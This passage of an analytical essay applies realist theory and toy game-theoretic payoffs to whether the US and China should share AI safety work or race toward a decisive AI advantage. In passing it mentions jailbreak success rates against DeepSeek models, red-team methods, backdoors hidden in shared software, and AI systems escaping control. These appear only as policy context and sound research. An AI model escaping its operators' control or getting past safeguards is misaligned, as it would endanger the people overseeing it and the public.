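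### What China says and does

Mearsheimer also makes an argument that does not depend on his theory. China has long wanted to rule Taiwan, take the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyu, control most of the South China Sea, and settle its border with India on its own terms. Achieving these aims would change who controls territory in the region. But a state could pursue them out of nationalism and stop once it had achieved them, so scholars have looked for signs of wider ambitions.

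In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), Alastair Iain Johnston looked mainly at China's behaviour. He counted the international organisations it had joined, assessed how far it followed prevailing rules on subjects such as trade, arms control and human rights, and looked for signs that it was arming or recruiting allies against the United States. China's record was mixed, but it had joined far more organisations since Mao's time, and Johnston found little sign of a determined effort to balance American power. He concluded that it was hard to call China a clearly revisionist state.

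An offensive realist can accept all of this. In 2003 China's economy was about a seventh the size of America's, and a weak state has good reason to follow the rules and wait.

Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) reaches a conclusion much closer to Mearsheimer's. Doshi read Communist Party speeches, documents and memoirs in Chinese and compared them with China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct. He thinks the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced China's leaders that the United States was their main threat. At first they tried quietly to blunt American power. Instead of building aircraft carriers, for example, they bought submarines, mines and missiles that could keep the US Navy away. After the financial crisis of 2008 they began to build their own dominance in Asia, with carriers, island bases and a new development bank. From about 2016, after Britain's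 vote to leave the European Union and Trump's election, their aims became global.

The timing fits Mearsheimer's theory, since Beijing's aims grew as the gap in power narrowed. But Doshi's explanation also relies heavily on the Party's nationalism and Leninist discipline, which a structural realist would leave out. The early phase is ambiguous too, because a government that simply feared the US Navy would also have bought mines and submarines.

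David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Does China Want?* (2025). They drew on some 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi to study how three expressions appear in Chinese rhetoric: "struggle", the claim that the East is rising while the West declines, and the statement that China has no intention of replacing the United States. They concluded that China's leaders care most about the stability of their own regime, and that their concerns abroad are borders, sovereignty and trade. According to the paper, China's territorial concerns are almost all about places that the region already accepts as Chinese, namely Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang.

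China's denials that it seeks dominance do not settle the question, because a government planning to displace a rival would also deny it. In 2015 Xi said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and within three years it had reportedly put missiles there. A large collection of Chinese texts can also mislead, because one document on military strategy may matter more than a thousand articles on Party discipline. Nor are all of China's territorial claims widely accepted. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that its claim to historic rights in the South China Sea had no legal basis. Most governments recognise Beijing rather than Taipei, but this does not mean that they would accept an invasion of Taiwan.

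One weakness of the charge of deception is that no text could count against it if hostile statements are taken to reveal China's aims and peaceful ones to conceal them. The Party also writes much of this material for its own officials, who need to know what their leaders want. Doshi relies on the same fact when he reads Party documents as evidence of a plan.

China's conduct does not settle the dispute either. It has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, which is some evidence that it is not bent on expansion, but its troops killed twenty Indian soldiers in a border clash in 2020. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. The larger arsenal could deter the United States from defending Taiwan, or it could ensure that enough missiles survive an American first strike to retaliate.

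Mearsheimer told Liu and colleagues that good US–China relations and a peaceful Chinese rise would prove him wrong. Poor relations would not confirm his theory, because states that want only to be safe can also arm against each other and quarrel, as defensive realists have long argued. Better evidence would come from how China behaves when expansion is easy, and from whether it stops after winning a particular dispute. There is good reason to think that China wants more influence in East Asia and fewer American forces near its coast. The evidence that it wants to dominate the region is weaker, and the evidence that anarchy compels it to want this is weaker still.

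### Thin and bounded orders

Mearsheimer does not expect China's aims, as he sees them, to end cooperation. He explains why in *Bound to Fail* (2019), an article on the decline of the international order that the United States led after the Cold War. He defines an order as a group of institutions that govern dealings among their members. An international order includes all the great powers. A bounded order leaves out at least one, and a single great power usually runs it. Either kind can be thick or thin, depending on how much it constrains its members.

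During the Cold War the two superpowers belonged to the same thin international order. Both sat in the United Nations and signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, since neither wanted more countries to have them. Each also ran its own thick bounded order, which included NATO on the American side and the Warsaw Pact on the Soviet side.

Mearsheimer expects a similar arrangement now, in which a thin international order helps rivals cooperate where they must, for example on arms control and the world economy. He expects China and the United States each to lead a bounded order, and the two orders to compete. This gives institutions a larger role than he allowed in 1994, when he thought they mattered only on the margins. He now calls orders indispensable, though he still thinks the great powers write the rules to suit themselves. By 2026 he was less hopeful about shared institutions.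 India's World reports his view that those that include China, Russia and the United States are becoming harder to operate.

A hotline for AI accidents would fit easily into a thin international order, as would a common rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. Arrangements among allies to share chips, models and military AI would belong to the bounded orders. Mearsheimer's theory therefore leaves room for some AI safety agreements between Washington and Beijing, though it offers little help in designing them. In *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, Karkour (2026) makes a similar complaint about Mearsheimer's work on China, Russia and Palestine, arguing that he describes limits on what states can do but says little about how policymakers should deal with the consequences.

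Limits on how powerful AI systems may become are much harder to fit into Mearsheimer's theory. An offensive realist would reject limits that only the United States and its allies observed. If China also took part, both governments would have to open data centres to some form of verification, in a field where each most wants to lead. That would require a far thicker international order than the one Mearsheimer expects.

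## Who gains more when rivals share AI safety work?

Cooperation on AI safety can mean warning each other about accidents, sharing ways to test AI systems, sharing research on making them behave as intended, agreeing how to protect them from theft, or limiting how powerful they may become. Whether a realist should object to any one of these depends on what each country would gain from it, whether it could turn the gain into power, and what it would have to reveal. A government could therefore sensibly accept one and refuse another.

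### The risks of helping a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish four risks of doing safety research with a rival:

- The work may advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, as a side effect.
- It may improve the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It may expose other secrets. A study of how AI could attack a country's computer networks, for example, requires detailed knowledge of those networks.
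- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides build together.

Only the danger of helping the rival more than oneself is a relative-gains problem in Grieco's sense. A state would not want a backdoor in its software even if it did not care about its relative position.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification covers methods for checking claims about an AI system or a data centre. Protocols are written standards and best practices, including those for reporting incidents and protecting AI models from theft. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for research. Evaluations are tests of what a system can do.

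| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

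Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't advise against the other two areas they consider. Verification confirms claims about a system without improving it, and protocols consist mostly of what everybody already knows.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. A protocol that only records common knowledge gives nothing away, but may change little for the same reason. Standard-setting is not neutral either. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards, and this has let China impose on foreign companies some standards that Chinese firms had promoted, although the paper treats such abuse as the exception.

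The table also leaves out alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A realist has most to worry about in this area.

A government deciding whether to share something also has to consider what its rival would learn anyway. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. RAND partly accepts the argument that withholding American techniques achieves little because Chinese researchers would soon discover most of them for themselves, but it argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

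### Incident warnings

Suppose an American company finds that a widely used type of AI system deletes data when given an unusual instruction, and Washington tells Beijing. China gains more from this warning, because it can avoid a failure that the Americans have already suffered. Next time, China may be the one to warn the United States. Over several years, the gains will probably be lopsided only if one country has many more accidents or is much more honest about them.

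Such a gain is hard to turn into power, since knowing how a system failed does not make one's own systems stronger. The main exception is a weakness that the recipient can exploit, such as a fault that lets an outsider take control of the system. Until everyone has repaired the fault, the recipient can use a warning about it to attack. The sender can deal with this by describing the danger at once and withholding the details until it has fixed its own systems.

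The United States might even learn more than China from talks about incident reporting. RAND noted in early 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also thinks Washington could learn from how China registers and tests AI models, although he opposes copying rules that conflict with American views on free speech.

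A warning also reveals that something went wrong, and perhaps how the sender noticed. Governments and companies dislike admitting failures, so they may keep quiet. Existing public databases rely on news reports, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and would miss anything that never reached the press. A state could therefore join a warning scheme and report very little. This is a form of cheating, but the other side loses only warnings it would not have received without the scheme.

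### Shared ways of testing

Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or escaping its operators' control. Sheehan thinks sharing approaches to such tests could be among the most valuable results of talks between the two countries.

China would probably learn more from shared safety work at first. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) describes an American system in which companies, independent testers and government bodies all examine models. Chinese regulators have concentrated on keeping out politically sensitive material. But the difference is narrowing. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of serious risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

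Under Grieco's verbal rule, Washington should not share its tests. But Americans are exposed to unsafe Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. Knight and Singer cite US government research on DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Standard tricks for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. The American government has a stake in the outcome, and Chinese models may have improved since, but the gap is large. Better tests would narrow it only if Chinese companies acted on the results.

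Better testing can make a state more powerful quite directly, because a good test of hacking ability also shows developers what to train for. Testers also try to find the limits of a model's abilities, and their techniques can improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" produced much better answers on many tasks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, some developers now build that instruction into their models. Tests for biological or cyber weapons raise a further problem, because designing the tests requires secret knowledge of the weapons.

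Knight and Singer propose that the United States and China share testing methods but not results. The two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to break a model's safeguards. They could also compare methods for laboratory studies that use harmless substitutes to measure whether AI helps people do dangerous work faster. Neither would disclose the tricks that worked or the biological details. On safeguards, they would discuss filters that sit outside a model but not its inner workings.

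This is a sensible line, but it limits the benefit as well as the risk. A test for dangerous biology is useful largely because of its questions, and a Chinese laboratory can already read a good deal of general advice about testing. Sharing the idea of a nuclear lock without its design worked because the idea was most of what Soviet engineers needed, but good AI tests may depend more on the details.

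Talks about testing could be useful even if neither side learned a new technique. Sheehan argues that without information about the other country's precautions, leaders in each will assume the other has none. He does not expect Americans to take Chinese promises on trust, but he thinks a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. This is the kind of reassurance needed in an assurance game.

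### Alignment research and capability spillover

Capability spillover happens when a safety technique also improves an AI's performance. The standard example, which both RAND and Bucknall et al. use, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly.

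Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. A country given RLHF to make its AI safer would also have received a better product.

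The size of the spillover determines how much k, the weight on relative gains, matters. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that A has a technique that would make an accident in B's systems less likely. The accident would hurt both countries equally, so the lower risk is worth 2 to each. If the technique also improves B's systems in a way worth 1 to B, B gains 3 in all, and sharing is worth 2 − k to A. A should share if k is below 2. With no spillover the gains are equal, and A should share whatever the value of k. Sheehan makes the same point with his own illustration, saying that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

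Spillover can also be slow and indirect. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, mainly so that developers can be sure it is safe. RAND notes that a few interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, because American export controls leave them short of advanced chips.

Sharing alignment research is also difficult because it helps whoever controls the system, whatever their goals. RAND notes that a developer can use RLHF to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns of the same danger but opposes stopping alignment research, because badly aligned systems have already contributed to deaths and could do far more harm as they become more independent. *Misalignment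 or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that obeys precisely will also obey people who want to do harm. It suggests research on preventing AI from seizing control without giving its operators finer control over everything it does. Rivals would have less reason to fear sharing that kind of work.

### Does safety training make a model stronger or weaker?

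Realists who worry about spillover assume that safety and capability rise together, and some evidence supports this. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with general ability. Apparent progress in safety may therefore just reflect greater capability.

More recent work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suggests that safety training can instead make models less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined a model trained first to reason and then to be safe. The first stage improved its reasoning but made it less safe, and the second restored its safety but weakened its reasoning somewhat. Even RLHF may not be a clear case of spillover. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which RLHF made models worse at translation,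 reading comprehension and answering general questions.

Researchers are trying to limit how much reasoning performance models lose in safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including safety training with shorter chains of reasoning and freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while training the rest for safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance compared with the original, and aims to improve safety with no such drop. If a technique succeeded, two rivals could both adopt it without either becoming weaker or giving the other a more capable model.

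The relative-gains objection does not apply to sharing a technique that weakens a model. But if safety training reduces performance, each country might decline to use it for fear that the other would not, even after they had shared their research. So sharing research may not be enough unless both governments also require their companies to apply it.

These studies measure reasoning and general knowledge, but an army also cares whether a system follows orders. A model that scored slightly lower in mathematics but stopped ignoring orders could be a better weapon. RAND compares safety techniques to "seatbelts and brakes" that might let Chinese organisations drive faster. More reliable AI would be more likely to be used in weapons and power stations, where its remaining faults could cause a crisis. Similarly, Washington did not share nuclear locks with Pakistan because it feared that Pakistan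 would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

The recent evidence therefore weakens the claim that alignment research makes a rival's AI cleverer, but it does not address the worry that the research makes that AI more usable. Americans gain from helping China control its AI if the greater danger is Chinese systems that nobody can control, but they lose if the greater danger is what Beijing would do with systems under its control.

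### Security practices

The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. The United States and China would both benefit if terrorists and criminals could not steal dangerous models from either country.

The country with the better models has more to protect, so the United States would probably gain more from a common security standard. American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private, while many leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Stronger security helps the leading country keep its lead by making its work harder to steal, even though it does not improve any model. Spies on both sides may also prefer a rival with poor security.

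Bucknall and colleagues accept that companies must keep their actual defences secret, and propose agreeing on general standards instead. These might include ways for an outsider to confirm, without seeing a company's weights, that the company protects them. Countries have long worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own systems private. Detailed discussion could reveal a weakness in defences already in use, so the talks would have to stay fairly general.

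A country can also improve security for everyone without negotiating. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the US government pay to repair weaknesses in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese organisations would benefit too, and American intelligence agencies would lose some ways into Chinese networks. The repairs may still be worthwhile for the United States, because its own companies and hospitals rely on the same software.

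### Why each side can call a limit unfair

Limits on AI development raise the relative-gains problem most sharply, but they also offer both countries a large benefit. According to *Against racing to AGI*, slowing down gives safety researchers more time. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to use AI systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replace them. A race also draws people and computers away from safety work. The extra time from slowing down is not itself a source of military power.

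The limit also affects each country's position in the race. Suppose, with made-up levels, that American AI has reached 10 and Chinese AI has reached 8. If both countries agree to a ceiling of 10, China can catch up and the United States gives up its lead. If each agrees to stay where it is, China remains behind permanently. If China is allowed to rise to 9, both could object, because the United States would lose half its lead and China would still be behind.

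Measured from today, a freeze takes away nothing that either country already has, so China would accept it under Grieco's formula. China objects because it would lose progress it expected to make. Suppose the safety benefit is worth 10 to each country, and China thinks that without a deal both would reach level 14. With a freeze, China then loses 6 levels and the United States loses 4. If each level is worth 1, China gains 4 overall and the United States gains 6. The deal is therefore worth 4 − 2k to China, which refuses if k is above 2.

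The Americans may have a different forecast. If they expect to reach 16 while China reaches 12, a common ceiling of 10 would lower them by 6 levels and China by only 2. The deal is worth 4 − 4k to them, so they refuse if k is above 1. Both governments can sincerely think they are giving up more, because each expects to do well in the race. They can't both be right, but neither can prove the other wrong before the race.

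How much either side has to lose depends partly on how far apart they are now, and estimates of that gap vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. On that measure, every leading model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

A later comparison from Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. This is only an indirect measure of how China compares, although several of the strongest open models are Chinese. One of them, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

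Official tests give broadly similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on a broader set of tests. In July the two bodies jointly examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it fell well short of the latest leading models.

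By contrast, the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a difference of a few per cent in scores may still represent several months of work. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. All these comparisons rely on models that outsiders can examine, so they may miss what companies have not yet released.

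A gap of four to eight months makes a limit easier to accept than a gap of several years would, because the United States would give up less and China would not be far behind. Brundage and Werner also think that China is bound to acquire very powerful AI, and that American controls on chip exports only postpone this. If they are right, the lead that Washington would give up would not have lasted anyway. But if AI systems began to speed up their own development, a six-month lead might be worth far more, and the fear of a decisive advantage would make both countries less willing to stop.

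### A loss that both would share

Avoiding a disaster may nonetheless be worth more to each country than winning. In the assurance game used earlier, a state gets 4 from mutual cooperation, 2 from mutual defection and 3 + 3k from defecting alone, so one with a k above 1/3 defects even if it trusts its partner to cooperate.

Now suppose that any defection brings a probability p of a disaster that costs each state L. Defecting alone is worth 3 + 3k − pL, and mutual cooperation is still worth 4. Cooperation is therefore better when

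pL > 3k − 1

If L is 100, the probability of disaster needed to make cooperation better depends on k as follows.

| k | Probability of disaster must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | 29% |

The shared loss has this effect because it leaves the gap in gains unchanged. The state that defects alone finishes 3 ahead of its partner whether or not the disaster happens. The expected loss therefore reduces its payoff in full, however much it values being ahead. Only a state that didn't care about its own survival could ignore a large enough loss, and realists think states do care.

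The result depends on the assumed loss and the probability of disaster. If the loss were 20, the probability would have to exceed 10 per cent at a k of 1 and 40 per cent at a k of 3. Even a loss of 100 would not sway an official who thinks the chance of an AI disaster is one in a thousand.

The shared danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which each state still needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. If the other state is going to race anyway, a state that holds back faces the same risk of disaster and also falls behind. It gets −3k − pL by holding back and 2 − pL by racing, so it races. At a k of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 38 per cent chance that the other will. At a k of 3, it has to be about 85 per cent sure.

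The example assumes that disaster is equally likely whether one state races or both do. If a second racer adds to the danger, a state may do best to hold back even if it knows its rival is racing. When k is 1, holding back is best if joining the race would raise the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points.

### Would both sides lose as much?

The argument depends heavily on the two states losing the same amount in a disaster. If A is considering defecting alone and a disaster would hurt B more than A, the disaster would widen A's lead, which A would count as a benefit. A then prefers to cooperate only if the probability of disaster is higher than the figure in the table.

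| Loss to A | Loss to B | At k = 1 | At k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 8% |
| 100 | 80 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 80 | 100 | 3.3% | 40% |
| 50 | 100 | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

In the bottom row, where k is 1, A expects to lose 50 but values B's extra loss at 50, so the two cancel out. This reasoning assumes a state that enjoys being ahead. A state that only minded falling behind would cooperate in every row. The reasoning also makes sense only for disasters that a country survives. If A fears B, an accident that cripples B's industry may make A somewhat safer, but A gains nothing from B's greater losses if everyone in both countries dies.

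Whether an AI disaster would harm both countries equally therefore depends on the kind of disaster. An AI system that escaped human control and was powerful enough to threaten humanity would threaten both alike. Knight and Singer add that someone in "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi" could use AI to make a pathogen or attack hospitals and power grids. But an engineered disease would do more harm where hospitals were weaker, and a failure in one country's power grid might not affect the other at all. Many of the accidents that governments are most likely to see in the next few years are probably local.

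One country might also face a loss that the other does not. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might neglect safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or even go to war. Mearsheimer counts a state's control of its own political order as part of its survival, so a government in that position might reasonably risk a shared disaster to avoid defeat by the United States, since both would threaten its survival. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Party.

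They argue that the two countries' interests diverge between the best and worst possible outcomes of AI, where the question is who gains more and who holds power. In the worst case, both want humanity to survive. They say less about the best case, but presumably AI that ended disease and made everyone rich would leave the two countries with less to fight over. They mention that President Trump called DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model a wake-up call for American companies in 2025, but also said that Americans would benefit from its efficiency.

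The shared-loss example supports their claim about the worst outcomes, so long as the disaster would strike both countries. A realist has more reason to doubt their claim about the best ones, because a country that received most of the new wealth might use it to dominate the others. The two countries would share an interest in the best outcome only if the benefits spread widely or neither had reason to fear the other's share.

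Most of what diplomats would negotiate lies somewhere between safety work to share and capabilities to compete over. Brundage and Werner admit that nobody can sort AI neatly into the two, and note that the same was true of nuclear technology. A government's view of a proposal will also depend on how likely it thinks a disaster is. If American officials think the chance is 10 per cent and Chinese officials think it is close to zero, the Americans may see a joint limit as a matter of survival while the Chinese see an attempt to keep them in second place.

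## Does the hope of a decisive AI advantage favour racing or restraint?

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let one state overpower its rivals. If such a lead is possible, even a government that is not unusually suspicious has reason to worry about relative gains. A rival with that lead could win a war with few losses, which is Powell's condition for fearing a partner's gains, and it might do so before the weaker state had time to arm. Any deal that brought the rival closer to such a lead would be bad, whatever its other benefits.

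### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. He expects superintelligence to give its owners a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons, and to let them dominate those who lack it. He concludes that the survival of the free world depends on staying ahead of China.

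Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He thought that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might devote more of its effort to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might have them alone, at least for a while. Because AI systems can help build better ones, even a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He therefore wanted strict controls on chip exports.

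A short lead looks valuable because AI might speed up its own development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at a hundred times human speed. They point out that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. If the leading country entered this phase seven months before its rival, the average gap Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, it would be almost six years ahead at the old pace by the time the rival entered it too.

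If being behind in AI meant defeat, the United States and China would be in a zero-sum game and would have nothing to negotiate. A realist could then accept everything institutionalists say about trade and ordinary arms control and still refuse to limit AI.

Amodei has since put more weight on restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The two essays need not contradict each other, because a country that is comfortably ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. Someone might therefore want export controls to lengthen the lead and then want the leader to slow down.

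### What else the same premises imply

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up and be able to defeat their nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes all this should also expect a race to bring war, loss of control and damage to democracy.

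A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, in the hope that a limited attack would not provoke a nuclear response. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger, and none of them helps the case for racing:

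- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to race against it.
- The leader might hide its progress. This would be hard, because the project would use huge amounts of electricity and computing power. Even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- The rival might expect to win. But then it must be close behind, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

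This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a lead and then use it for safety, because a lead long enough to allow caution is also the kind most likely to make a rival attack. Espionage doesn't solve the problem. If the rival can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

If the racers' premises are right, loss of control is also more dangerous and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. And a lead is decisive only if AI improves very quickly, which leaves developers little time to find out whether their methods of control still work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

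The threat to democracy arises in a similar way. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, an agency or the head of the project, would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces as over China. Speed and secrecy would leave the public little chance to object. Mearsheimer's idea of survival includes a state's political order, so a realist has reason to treat this as more than a domestic matter. But the danger may restrain Washington more than Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party would also fear losing control to a faction or a company, but it has no elections or independent courts to protect.

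### Is it really an assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that is sure its rival will hold back does best to hold back too, because it gets 10 instead of 2. Holding back is still the better choice as long as the state thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so an agreement could work with quite imperfect verification.

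Concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder, though less so than in the earlier stag hunt. A state that races alone finishes 2 ahead of its rival, so its payoff under Grieco's formula is 2 + 2k. When k is 1, it should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. When k is above 4, it races whatever it expects its rival to do, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

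The argument depends on the value of 2 for racing alone, which supporters of racing would not accept. *Against racing to AGI* represents their view as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. To reflect the dangers of a race, the paper lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes an agreement more valuable to both sides, but each would still race, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The dangers produce an assurance game only if they also make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. That is plausible if a lone project could provoke an attack or escape control, but a government confident in its engineers and air defences might disagree.

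Katzke and Futerman admit that a threat to all of humanity does not guarantee restraint. In their example, the United States is close to building a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it regards as equally bad. Its chance of survival is therefore 90 per cent if it goes ahead and 80 per cent if it holds back, so it goes ahead. Restraint becomes the safer choice only if an agreement can reduce the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

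Katzke and Futerman think verification could do this, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no part of the economy would yet depend on the system. They take these two criteria from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study how the nature of a technology affects arms control. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and closely mixed. Katzke and Futerman agree, but think a superintelligence project would stand out. They concede that it might not if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing power.

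### Comparing the chances of survival

One can make the choice clearer by asking which policy gives a state the better chance of surviving. Let w be its chance of winning a race, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe even if it wins, and d the chance that, if it holds back, its rival cheats with fatal results. Racing is the safer choice when

w(1 − c) > 1 − d

The table gives two cases with made-up numbers.

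| | Chance of winning (w) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Chance of fatal cheating (d) | Survival if it races | Survival if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 60% | 15% | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| Commanding lead | 95% | 2% | 10% | 93% | 90% |

In the close race, holding back is much safer, and racing becomes the better choice only if the chance of fatal cheating exceeds 49 per cent. With a commanding lead, racing is slightly safer, but better verification could make holding back safer by cutting the chance of cheating below about 7 per cent. If the chance of cheating is 10 per cent, a state should not race unless it is more than 90 per cent sure of winning, even if it sees no danger of catastrophe. Few governments could honestly claim that much confidence with a lead of four to eight months.

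The two countries' chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so at most one of them can have a commanding lead. If that country races, the other is left with a 5 per cent chance of winning. Attacking the leader's data centres would then look better than waiting, even if it offered only a 10 per cent chance of survival. If the leader faces a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in a war started by such an attack, its chance of surviving a race falls from 93 to 88 per cent, and holding back is safer again. This supports Katzke and Futerman, because a leader is most tempted to race when its rival has the least to lose by attacking.

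The argument does not help a state whose rival is certain to race. On these assumptions, holding back would mean almost certain destruction, so even a poor chance of winning would be better. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, concludes that both countries are already in roughly this position. It argues that each fears the other's victory more than a disaster, and that ignoring the danger is rational because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize.

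That does not follow, because a danger that also threatens the rival still reduces the racer's own prospects in full, as in the shared-loss example. A state can disregard the danger only if its rival would create the same danger anyway, so the argument assumes that the rival will race. *Against racing to AGI* questions that assumption, since what one country does affects whether the other races.

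### If nuclear weapons still protect the loser

The comparison equates losing the race with destruction, which is reasonable only if the winner's AI could disable the loser's nuclear weapons or defend against them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly. They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overwhelm its rivals with cyberattacks or drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons.

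Suppose a state that loses the race has a 95 per cent chance of deterring the winner, though the winner's AI may still cause a catastrophe. The same applies if the state holds back and its rival cheats.

| | Survival if it races | Survival if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Close race | 83% | 98% |
| Commanding lead | 97.8% | 99.3% |

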